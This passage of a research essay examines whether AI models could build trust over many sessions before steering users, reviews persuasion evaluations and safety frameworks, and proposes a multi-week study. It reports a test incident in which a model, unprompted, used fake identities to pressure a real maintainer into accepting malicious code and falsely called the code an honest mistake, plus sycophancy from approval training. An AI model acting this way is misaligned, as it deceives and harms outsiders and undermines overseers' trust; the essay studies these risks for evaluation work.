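A milder version happened in a real product in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

These cases show that training on approval can teach a model to please people in ways that harm them, and even to treat susceptible people differently. But the approval came quickly in both cases, so neither shows a model learning to hold back in one conversation to gain more in a later one. Whether training would teach that depends on what it scores.

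Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant earns commission on sales and can talk to each user up to ten times. If it pitches a product in the first conversation, 10% of users buy it and the others never come back. If it only helps in the first nine conversations and pitches in the tenth, 30% buy. Training that scores each conversation by its own sales gives an early pitch 0.10 on average and a helpful conversation nothing, so the model learns to pitch at once. Training that scores all ten conversations together gives 0.10 on average for pitching at once and 0.30 for waiting, so the model learns to wait. It can learn this without thinking of it as a plan, because training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the higher score.

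A company that trained its assistant by rewarding it for renewed subscriptions, or for purchases over several months, would be using something like the second method. A company that rewards agents for finishing long tasks might be doing so too. If a task takes weeks and depends on someone's cooperation, an agent rewarded for finishing it is partly being rewarded for winning that person over.

### Fake people, but no friendship

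The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found the closest thing to a real case in July 2026. It was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that after its permitted attempts failed, the model picked an open-source project run by people with no connection to the test and submitted a change containing malicious code. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world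 harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, which an error in the instructions had made harder in some runs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, most of them less serious than this one.

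In October AISI published a longer investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the incident in simulation. The researchers edited the summary the model worked from, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that doing so would harm someone. The researchers then gave eight models 100 invented hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while no other model exceeded 8%.

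Newer Anthropic models did so in 1% of attempts or fewer, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models were careful only because they had noticed the test.

The incident shows that a model can invent people and use them to influence a human without being told to. But the order of events was nearly the reverse of staged persuasion. In XenoSpectrum's account, which mentions no earlier useful contribution, the malicious change came first and the social pressure followed. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried again. AISI adds that the model considered starting again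 under a new identity. The model was persistent, but all of this happened between 25 and 28 July.

A human attacker has patiently built trust in the same setting. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. They then added a hidden way into other people's computers, which an engineer discovered in March 2024. Other accounts, probably fake, had earlier pressed the original maintainer to accept more help.

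Mythos 5's haste may have had more to do with the test than with the model. Each run had a text limit, and XenoSpectrum reports that this one ended when the model reached it. The model could not have waited six months to gain a maintainer's trust. The replays were even shorter, at 50 turns each. The incident is therefore weak evidence that models are impatient, and no evidence that they are patient. A model running for months as a sales agent would have much more time to build trust.

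AISI found that an agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. The evaluators had given all these agents the same task, so the agents passed on a means of pursuing the goal rather than the goal itself. An agent could keep a persona going across runs in the same way, without any built-in memory.

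### Why a model might never learn to wait

There is a good argument that ordinary training won't produce staged persuasion. Training produces whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to find, and a quick pitch to a stranger already works well. Building trust first would have to work better by enough to make up for the delay, and there is little evidence so far that it would.

Delay also makes the strategy hard to learn. If a user buys something after ten conversations spread over two months, it is hard to tell which of several hundred messages helped. Most of them probably didn't, and the user may have bought the product because a friend recommended it. Learning from such a signal takes many users and a lot of time, whereas a rating at the end of a conversation is immediate and easy to collect. A model would also need to carry its plan from one conversation to the next. A typical assistant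 would have to do this through a few notes about the user, which the user can often read and delete.

Companies also train against manipulation, but the UK incident shows that this training can fall well short on a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect training favoured models that reasoned their way to whatever conclusion let them finish the job, though they call their evidence indirect. If they are right, the argument from ordinary training is weaker for agents that work toward a result for weeks and keep their own files than for chatbots that hold short conversations.

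It also assumes that someone or something has to learn the whole sequence. Trust can build up for one reason and become useful for another, as may have happened when the Turkish Twitter account changed hands. An assistant's users could be in the same position as that account's followers. An assistant might spend a year helping someone with recipes, letters and a difficult landlord, and seem to know them because it remembers past conversations. Then the company might add sponsored answers, or release a retrained version with an unnoticed slant on some political question. The person would still ask it for advice because it had been helpful before the change.

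In that case nobody chose the friendly stage as preparation, so the sequence would not meet any test that requires intent. It could still have the same effect on the user as a planned sequence, if the earlier contact does make the later steering stronger. An investigator who searched the assistant's reasoning for a plan to win the user's trust would find none.

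## What do current tests of AI persuasion measure, and what do they miss?

Most current tests measure how much one conversation with an AI model changes what people believe or do by the end of the sitting. They can't detect influence that a model builds in one conversation and uses in another. Neither the EU's rules on manipulation nor the main safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic specify how long developers should test for such influence. Still, researchers have good reasons to use short tests, which are cheap, fast and relatively safe for participants.

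### Two ratings and a conversation

In a standard single-session test, a participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talks with a model for a few minutes, then rates the statement again. Researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group, which might read a short text or talk about something unrelated. They need this group because people's answers can change when they face the same question twice. If the people who talked with the model move an average of 10 points toward its position and the control group moves 2, the conversation's effect is 8 points.

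Some researchers survey participants again later. Hackenburg and colleagues did this and found that more than a third of a conversation's effect remained after a month. A later survey measures how long the effect of one conversation lasts, but not what a second conversation with the same model would have added.

### Nine experiments at Google DeepMind

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published one of the most detailed persuasion tests by an AI developer. They ran nine experiments on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

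In each experiment, two of the three groups had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. For one group (explicit steering), the model was instructed to use particular manipulative techniques. For the other (non-explicit steering), it was given the goal but instructed not to deceive people or invent information. The control group turned over cards with written arguments that also favoured one side. The results therefore show how much more effect a one-sided conversation has than one-sided reading, which is less than the conversation's whole effect.

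The researchers also tested whether people would act on their beliefs. After discussing a policy, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a £1 bonus on their chosen mix. In the health experiments, they compared two supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but participants didn't learn this until the end.

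| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
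| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The rows about switching include only people who started out on the opposite side from the model or the cards. The figures in brackets are odds ratios, and a ratio above 1 means the model did better than the cards. On policy, for example, 174 people switched after reading the cards and 379 didn't, which gives odds of 0.46. After non-explicit steering, 232 switched and 276 didn't, which gives odds of 0.84. The odds ratio is 0.84 divided by 0.46, or about 1.83.

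The model changed opinions more than it changed what people did with their money. On policy, the share of people who switched sides was about 14 percentage points higher after non-explicit steering than after the cards, but the difference in donations was under 3 points and could easily be due to chance. The model significantly increased the number of people who committed money to their choice only in the finance experiments.

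The effects also depended on what the chatbot was compared with. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, influenced people more than the cards on other subjects did, so the health chatbot was measured against a stronger baseline. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less helpful, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be partly due to its safety training. Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US.

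A short test can also overstate persuasion. Participants had to stay in their browser window throughout, so they couldn't look up what the model had told them or ask a friend about it, as a real user could over several weeks.

Akbulut and colleagues discuss several limits of their study, such as its use of text alone and its focus on individuals, but they don't mention the length of contact. They do suggest testing companionship and romance, where people would normally talk to the same partner for weeks. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says Google DeepMind's next steps are to study deeply held beliefs, audio, video, images and AI agents, but doesn't list longer contact.

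### Why counting techniques doesn't predict persuasion

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge search the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people distrust those around them. The judge found at least one technique in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. But none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two groups.

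This may be partly because some techniques work badly. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned another group or cast doubt on their sources. Fear and guilt were among the three most common techniques, so a lot of what the model wrote when told to manipulate may not have helped. But these are only correlations. If the model resorted to guilt when someone was already refusing to change their mind, guilt would look ineffective even if it worked.

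The model could also persuade people without manipulation. Under both kinds of steering, it could give facts and reasons, which seem to account for much of the persuasion in other experiments. The study's measure of efficacy counts every change of mind, whether manipulation or an ordinary argument caused it.

Propensity is also hard to measure. The judge was correct on about 95% of the clear examples that experts had labelled, but on a harder set with many borderline cases, it matched human raters only 57% of the time.

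Explicit steering sometimes made the model more persuasive. In the health experiments, 55% of people switched supplements under explicit steering and 41% under non-explicit steering. So a developer may learn something about the risk by counting manipulative techniques, but this can't replace measuring what happened to people.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in conversations about everyday advice. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and the UK chose a practical question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. For some participants, the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or beneficial to the user. Participants rated a related statement immediately before and after the conversation.

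The researchers then scored the transcripts with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, but the scores didn't track how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models did better when asked to predict the change directly. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual change, but some models consistently guessed too high or too low.

One of the hidden incentives was to make users more dependent on the assistant. A company would profit from that dependence when a lonely user came back for more conversations. But the study measured only whether people agreed more that AI can provide emotional support, and it had no follow-up. Shen and colleagues' classification of manipulation includes targeting that adapts to one person over a long period, which they couldn't observe in this experiment.

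### Different tasks, different rankings

Tests without human participants cost even less. DarkBench checks a model's individual replies for flattery and tricks for keeping users engaged, while OpenDeception runs longer simulated conversations. These benchmarks can show what a model writes, but not whether it would change a real person's mind.

Models may also behave differently with simulated people than with real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues tested explicit steering on simulated participants, 64.5% of responses contained manipulative techniques, about twice the rate with real people. They think this is probably because simulated and real participants converse differently.

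In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested whether a model that manipulates often in one task also does so in others. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six simulated settings, including bargaining, selling a product with known defects, and sorting someone's email. For five of the settings, they ranked the models by how often each one manipulated when its instructions allowed it.

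On average, the models' rankings on one task had almost no relationship to their rankings on another. The mean correlation across the ten pairs of tasks was 0.055, on a scale where 1 means two tasks put the models in the same order and −1 means the order is reversed. The model that scored highest for manipulation in the debates scored lowest in the sales task.

With only six models, each of those ten correlations is very uncertain. The debates also measured how well a model shifted the beliefs of simulated jurors, while the sales task measured whether it gave misleading or false answers, so some of the mismatch may be another example of the gap between propensity and efficacy. Still, a developer can't safely assume that a model's result in one short test will carry over to another, let alone to several weeks of contact.

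### Earlier tests of rapport

Google DeepMind tested friendliness more directly in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024), where paid participants talked to the company's early Gemini models. In a test called Charm Offensive, a model tried to build rapport with participants, who then said what they thought of it. In Hidden Agenda, a model chatted with a participant while secretly trying to get them to click a link, look up an email address or run some code.

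Researchers measured rapport in one of these tests and compliance in the other. Together, the tests covered both parts of staged persuasion, but they couldn't show whether people who had come to like a model were more willing to do what it asked.

OpenAI tested persuasion using games between models. In MakeMePay, a model posing as a con artist tried to get another model to hand over part of an imaginary $100. In MakeMeSay, it had to trick the other model into saying a secret word. These games rewarded indirect approaches, but each lasted one conversation and had no human target.

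The models in these tests are now several generations old, so their scores provide little evidence about current systems. Google DeepMind moved on to larger human experiments. A company representative told Axios about a new set of tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The company also used the methods of Akbulut and colleagues to assess Gemini 3 Pro before publishing those methods in full. OpenAI now relies mainly on monitoring how people use its models after release.

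### What company frameworks and EU rules require

Under its first Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, OpenAI tracked persuasion and three other risks and graded each from low to critical. In April 2025 it published a revised version that no longer tracked persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

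OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems persuasion poses needed solutions across society. The blogger thezvi quotes and rejects this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) was more sympathetic, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model is released.

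OpenAI has since included manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with EU and Californian rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control over a model. It defines capability levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation, and calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better against influence operations than testing models beforehand.

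Monitoring could help detect staged persuasion, because a company's logs can cover months of contact between a model and the same user. But logs don't record whether the user's beliefs changed. The content filters' failure to catch romance-baiting chats also suggests that the friendly stage may contain nothing to flag.

Google DeepMind (2025) took the opposite course and added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets an exploratory threshold for models that could cause harm on a severe scale by systematically and substantially changing what people believe and do in high-stakes situations. The framework says this change would happen "over the course of interactions with the model", but doesn't specify how many interactions or over what period. Google DeepMind recommends fairly modest security for such a model, partly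 because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly. A test that looks only for fast effects could miss that harm.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for persuasion. It says that developers of highly trusted AI systems will probably need evidence that their models aren't inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users, but it sets no period for gathering that evidence. Anthropic covers harmful manipulation in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which sorts models into tiers by capability. The company's short description of it doesn't mention a time span.

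Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities, if they distort people's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble states that harm can accumulate over time but doesn't specify a period. A year of friendly conversations wouldn't break the rule unless they caused or were likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause real harm in an experiment, so they must measure smaller effects and judge what those imply.

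The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and gives developers of the most capable models one way to show that they are following the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess and reduce several systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The Code emphasizes influence that people can't reasonably detect and that occurs over several turns of conversation. This wording fits hidden steering well, but even a ten-minute chat has several turns, so the Code doesn't clearly require developers to study the same person over more than one day.

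### Passing today and persuading later

Suppose an assistant has a hidden goal of getting people to move their savings into a particular fund. In the first conversation, it helps someone plan a household budget and doesn't mention the fund. Two weeks later, the same person asks about savings and the assistant recommends it. The company that makes the assistant treats any shift of 5 points or more, on a 100-point scale, as a warning. All the numbers here are invented:

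| Who talks with the assistant | What happens | Shift toward the fund, compared with a control group |
|---|---|---|
| New user | Help with a budget | 0 points |
| New user | Recommendation of the fund | 4 points |
| Returning user who got help with a budget | Recommendation of the fund | 9 points |

A single-session test of the budget conversation finds no effect and probably no manipulative techniques. A test of the recommendation on new users finds a 4-point shift, which is below the warning level. The assistant passes both tests, but it shifts returning users by 9 points. Prior contact adds 5 of those points, which neither test could detect because none of the participants had used the assistant before.

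A test might also prevent the model from using the strategy. The model in the Google DeepMind study had a goal to achieve in the current conversation, with a person it would never interact with again, so even a model that could build trust first would have had no reason to wait.

Even a test with several rounds can miss a late change in behaviour if it averages the results. In one of Zaman and colleagues' settings, players receive 20 tokens in each of eight rounds and decide how many to contribute to a common pool. The main score is based on the average share a model keeps. A model that contributed all its tokens for seven rounds and none in the last would keep an average of 12.5%. So would a model that alternated between contributing 17 and 18 tokens, but only the first has behaved as though it were building trust to exploit later. Zaman and colleagues kept full logs, so other researchers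 could look for this pattern.

Real assistants may not gain 5 points from prior contact, or anything at all. In the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, eight weeks of hidden steering barely changed people's views on basic income. The savings example shows only that a low score in a single session doesn't rule out a larger effect later. In its framework, OpenAI sensibly treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use.

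### The case for short tests

A high score on a short test is useful evidence even if the test misses slower kinds of influence. If a model can persuade thousands of strangers in ten minutes, its developer doesn't need a two-month study to know there is a problem. In the experiment on basic income, one open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden steering, so a single-session test would have detected the more persuasive method.

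Longer studies are also expensive. At the $4 a week that Velez and colleagues paid, eight weeks of payments to 3,160 people could reach about $101,000, not counting the four weeks of ordinary use, the surveys and the software. With the same money, a developer could run short tests on more topics and in more countries, which would be useful because the results at Google DeepMind varied so much between topics and countries.

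The speed of testing may matter even more. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to run more experiments on how much AI helps people cause harm. They accept that fixed benchmarks miss harms that emerge through sustained interaction. But they warn that large human studies can take months while models advance from week to week, so repeating a full study too often could halt evaluation.

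One proposal is to use cheap benchmarks to predict how new models would perform in human trials, and to save the trials themselves for spot checks and worrying cases. This would be difficult for persuasion at present, because how often a model uses manipulative techniques doesn't reliably predict how much it changes people's beliefs, and model rankings vary from task to task.

A short test also makes it easier to tell what caused a change. Few people drop out in the minutes between the two ratings, and little happens in the news. Longer studies can lose most of their participants, as Carrillo and colleagues' four-week study did. If people who dislike being steered leave first, those who remain in the steered group will be more receptive than those in the control group, and random assignment will no longer guarantee a fair comparison.

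Short tests are safer for participants too. The people in Google DeepMind's study were misled for one sitting, then watched a debriefing video and took a compulsory quiz on it. A study of trust-building might have to deceive people for weeks, and some could become attached to their chat partner, a risk that Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial illustrates. But a prompt debriefing also limits what researchers can learn. Once participants know what the model was trying to do, researchers can't test whether they would still have trusted it two weeks later.

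## How could a test detect trust-building that pays off later?

A test could have people use an AI assistant for several weeks before it argues for something, then compare them with people who hear the same arguments from an assistant they have just started using. Such a study would need nearly 4,000 participants to detect a modest effect. Tests with simulated users are much cheaper and can show whether a model prepares people for later persuasion. But simulated users may not trust a model the way people do, and the newest models often recognize tests.

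### Two assistants and four groups

Suppose researchers build two assistants, Robin and Wren, on the same model but with different names, writing styles and memories. For four weeks, a random half of the participants use Robin for ordinary tasks such as planning meals, and the other half use Wren. In week five, everyone uses Robin. It argues to a random half of each group that public libraries should stop fining people for late books, and it discusses something unrelated with the rest.

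| | Robin argues against fines | Robin discusses something else |
|---|---|---|
| Used Robin for four weeks | Steered with prior contact | Unsteered with prior contact |
| Used Wren for four weeks | Steered without prior contact | Unsteered without prior contact |

Researchers need these four groups to calculate the added effect of prior contact. The second assistant matters because a month with any chatbot may make people more comfortable taking advice from one. If the comparison group had no assistant during those weeks, researchers could mistake that comfort for trust in Robin. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla could have completed this design by giving some participants a different assistant for the first four weeks.

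One of the two assistants may simply be more likeable. Researchers can control for this by swapping the assistants' roles for half of the participants, who would all meet Wren in week five.

The test also has to give everyone the same arguments. Otherwise long-time users might chat longer and hear more claims, which would be a gain in reach. In an experiment on AI models, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by writing each persuasive message once and reusing it in every condition (*Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*). A human study could do the same with Robin's main argument, then allow a fixed number of replies.

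After four weeks, Robin will also have notes about its users, and these notes, rather than the users' trust, might make it more persuasive. Two more groups could separate these explanations. Both would talk to an unfamiliar assistant that had a copy of Robin's notes about them, and it would steer only one of the groups. This would increase the number of participants by half. Personalization has added so little to persuasion in short experiments that a first study could reasonably leave these groups out.

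### What to measure, and when

| When | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Before week one | Opinion of library fines from 0 to 100, among questions on other subjects; general trust in people and in AI |
| Start of week five, after one ordinary task with Robin | Trust in Robin |
| Right after the steering | Opinion of fines; whether people sign a petition or donate part of a bonus |
| The next day, after everyone reads the case for fines | How much of the change in opinion remains |
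| End of week five, when payments stop | Whether people keep using Robin |
| Week nine | Opinion of fines and trust in Robin |

Researchers should measure trust before the steering begins, so that agreeing with Robin can't affect the rating. They also need to separate trust in Robin from a general tendency to trust people. Gressel and colleagues measured their volunteers' general trust in other people for this purpose, and Carrillo and colleagues measured trust in language models before every conversation.

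People's answers about trust may not match their behaviour. Researchers could check this by having Robin suggest an answer to a neutral question, such as how much a ferry weighs, and measuring how far people move their estimates toward it. The petition and donation, which Akbulut and colleagues used at Google DeepMind, test whether a new opinion leads to action.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, 2026) recorded people's beliefs several times during a conversation and found two groups whose beliefs changed in different patterns. Similar records could show whether long-time users accept Robin's first claim or need to hear the whole argument. But repeated questions about fines would reveal what the study is about, so it would be safer to ask only a small random sample of users.

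The reading people do the next day tests whether the shift in their beliefs resists correction. Suppose Robin moved its long-time users by 8 points and its new users by 3. If those shifts fall to 6 and 1 after people read the other side, both groups have lost 2 points, and trust hasn't made the shift harder to correct. If long-time users stay at 8 while new users fall to 1, trust probably has. Everyone reads the same text, including people Robin didn't steer, so researchers can subtract the effect of the reading itself.

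*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) gives a reason to measure recovery separately from the immediate effect. In its experiment with 120 people, manipulative appeals to authority had the largest immediate effect, and people recovered from them most slowly. A trusted assistant might have similar authority, though the experiment didn't test one.

Participants' willingness to continue indicates how many people the persuader loses by steering. Once payments stop, people who feel cheated can leave, and an operator who gains 5 points of persuasion but loses half the audience may be worse off.

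### How many people the study needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none (the 5% significance level).

With *n* people in each group and a standard deviation of σ, each group's average has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of σ/√*n*. The added effect combines four averages, and their chance errors add up to a standard error of 2σ/√*n*. For 80% power at the 5% level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. This gives the number of people in each group:

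**n = (2.8 × 2σ ÷ added effect)²**

On a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, detecting an added effect of 3 points takes (140 ÷ 3)², or about 2,178 people in each of four groups, for a total of about 8,711. Detecting a 3-point difference between just two groups would take a quarter of that total.

Asking for participants' opinions before week one reduces the number of people the study needs. If the first rating correlates at 0.8 with the final one, it explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in final answers. Only the remaining 36% is noise that can hide an effect, so the study needs 36% as many people, or about 784 per group. If 20% of participants drop out, researchers have to recruit 980 per group.

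| Assumptions | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3-point effect, no earlier rating | 2,178 | 8,711 |
| 3-point effect, correlation of 0.8 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 3-point effect, correlation of 0.8, 20% dropout | 980 | 3,920 |
| 3-point effect, correlation of 0.6, 20% dropout | 1,742 | 6,969 |
| 1.5-point effect, correlation of 0.8, 20% dropout | 3,920 | 15,680 |

A correlation of 0.8 may be optimistic over several weeks. It implies that people's two answers would typically differ by about 13 points even if nobody tried to persuade them. Shen and colleagues found that answers changed by an average of 15.8 points, in either direction, within a single sitting. Persuasion caused some of that change, but over a month, news and conversations with friends will also change people's answers.

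The dropout figure could be optimistic too, given how few people finished Carrillo and colleagues' four-week study.

Smaller trials can work when researchers expect larger effects. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a two-group trial of a single chatbot session. The trial aimed to recruit 220 people and detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations after a week, compared with 0.12 for the 3-point difference here.

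If a well-run study with 784 people finishing per group estimated no added effect, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2.1 points on either side of zero. That would rule out an added effect of 5 points but not of 1 point. Velez and colleagues found weak evidence that people who already trusted the assistant were more persuadable, by about 1 point on this scale. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 7,000 people per group, even with no dropout.

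### When the wrong people leave

Suppose the steering moves half of Robin's long-time users by 10 points and doesn't move the other half, for an average of 5. If 40% of the unmoved users quit in annoyance and nobody else in the study leaves, the average among the remaining long-time users is 6.25 points. Researchers who analyze only the remaining users will then overestimate the effect of prior contact by 1.25 points.

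Equal dropout rates don't rule out this problem. In the example, 20% of Robin's long-time users dropped out. If 20% of every other group also dropped out, but for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as holidays, the rates would match and the result would still be 1.25 points too high.

Researchers can reduce the bias by waiting until the end of week four to decide at random whom Robin will steer. People who stop using the assistant before then can't have left because of the steering. If people quit later, researchers should still offer to pay them to answer the final surveys. Researchers can also recalculate the result assuming that people who didn't answer didn't change their beliefs. If the added effect then disappears, the original result depends too much on who stayed.

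### Would the model prepare people for persuasion?

The human study tests a strategy that researchers designed. To find out whether a model would use such a strategy on its own, researchers can give it an aim and watch how it treats simulated users, played by other AI models, over many sessions. Each simulated user needs a personality, a life that continues between sessions and a memory of earlier conversations. The model under test also needs a memory, as well as evidence that it will meet the same user again.

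Suppose the aim is again to get people to move their savings into a particular fund. Researchers can tell the model about it at different times:

| When the model learns its aim | Sessions 1 to 9 | Session 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Ordinary help | Ordinary help |
| Before session 1 | Ordinary help, possibly with preparation | Recommends the fund |
| Before session 10 | Ordinary help | Recommends the fund |
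| Before its only session with a new user | None | Recommends the fund |

If a model given its aim at the start asks about savings in session two much more often than a model with no aim, it is probably preparing. A model given its aim just before session ten can't have prepared, so if it persuades its existing users better than new ones, the difference comes from ordinary contact. If the model given its aim at the start persuades its existing users better still, preparation has added to that effect.

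The model might not wait until session ten, so researchers should record when it first mentions the fund. They can also vary how many sessions they tell it to expect. If it starts steering immediately when told to expect one session, but only in session eight when told to expect ten, it is timing the steering to the number of sessions it expects.

### Scoring the whole history

Content filters missed romance-baiting because they judged one message at a time. A judge looking for staged persuasion, whether a person or an AI model, should read all ten sessions in order and answer questions such as:

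- Did the model ask about the user's money or fears before it had a reason to?
- Did it use the answers later to support its recommendation?
- Did it discourage the user from asking anyone else?
- Did it recommend the fund only after the user had shown trust?

One conversation history rarely proves anything, because a good assistant might also ask about money. Judges should score histories with and without a hidden aim, not knowing which are which, and researchers should then compare the totals for the two groups. If the model asked early questions about savings in 45% of histories with the aim and 12% of those without (invented figures), friendliness would not easily explain the difference.

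AI judges make this affordable but aren't very accurate yet. On a small set of conversations, scores from Shen and colleagues' AI judge had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings. The judge's average score for pursuing a hidden incentive was 2.17 out of 5 in conversations that had one and 1.17 in those that didn't. Those were single conversations, and there is more for a judge to miss in a ten-session history. Researchers could check for this by shuffling the sessions and scoring them again. If the scores don't change, the judge probably isn't using the order of events, which distinguishes staged persuasion from ordinary persuasion.

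### What a multi-session benchmark tracks

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,400 invented conversation histories, each with 10 to 50 sessions at least a simulated day apart. Trained annotators wrote 40% of the histories, and an AI model generated the rest. Between sessions, a user's beliefs about health, politics, personal values or products may stay the same or change in response to new evidence. The user may also contradict an earlier statement, or the conversation may push them toward another view without evidence.

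The tested models read a session, in some cases along with five relevant earlier ones, and estimate what the user now believes. *BeliefShift* gives each model four scores:

| Score | What it is meant to measure |
|---|---|
| Belief Revision Accuracy | Whether the model follows changes that new evidence caused |
| Drift Coherence Score | Whether the model resists changes when there is no new evidence |
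| Contradiction Resolution Rate | Whether the model notices and deals with contradictions |
| Evidence Sensitivity Index | Whether the model updates its estimate more often with evidence than without |

When GPT-4o could see earlier sessions, its accuracy on evidence-based changes of mind rose from 0.71 to 0.83, the highest of the seven models. Its drift score, where higher means better resistance, stayed low at 0.61. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest drift score, 0.81, but lower accuracy, 0.74. Myakala and colleagues conclude that models good at following real changes of mind are bad at resisting drift.

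The formula for the drift score makes that conclusion doubtful. It compares the direction the model's estimate moved with the direction the user's belief moved. If the belief didn't change, the published formula gives a perfect score of 1 whatever the model estimated. If the belief changed and the model's estimate followed it exactly, the score is 0. A model that tracks users' beliefs accurately can therefore get a bad drift score, which might produce some of the apparent trade-off.

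A bigger limitation for studying staged persuasion is that *BeliefShift* scripts its users' beliefs in advance, so it can show how well a model tracks users' beliefs over time but not whether the model changes them. The benchmark also doesn't measure trust, and the models it tested are now several generations old.

A test of staged persuasion could still borrow the practice of logging new evidence in each session. If a simulated user moves money into the fund after interest rates change, the log shows a good reason for the move. If the user does so after nine pleasant chats and no new information, the model's influence is a more likely explanation.

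### Does simulated trust resemble human trust?

Buyl and colleagues tested whether small talk makes AI models easier to persuade. Two copies of the same model chatted for three turns each, then one challenged the other's answer to a contentious question or its choice between two politicians. Across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, building trust first made the models change their answers more often. The arguments were identical with and without the small talk, so the prior contact seems to have added to their effect, at least between AI models.

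But what the models said about trust was a poor guide to their behaviour. DeepSeek-V3's answers to a trust questionnaire barely changed after the small talk, yet the small talk made it especially easy to persuade. It also became less willing to invest money with its partner when the stakes were high. Across the different ways of building trust, questionnaire scores had either little correlation or a strong negative correlation with the other measures. Asking a simulated user how much it trusts an assistant may therefore reveal little about what it will do.

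A model simulating a user can become agreeable after three friendly messages because it tends to continue a conversation in the same tone, whereas a person who trusts an assistant after a month has seen whether its advice worked. The two may respond differently when the assistant changes the subject, and the simulated user may be less likely to react as if it had been cheated.

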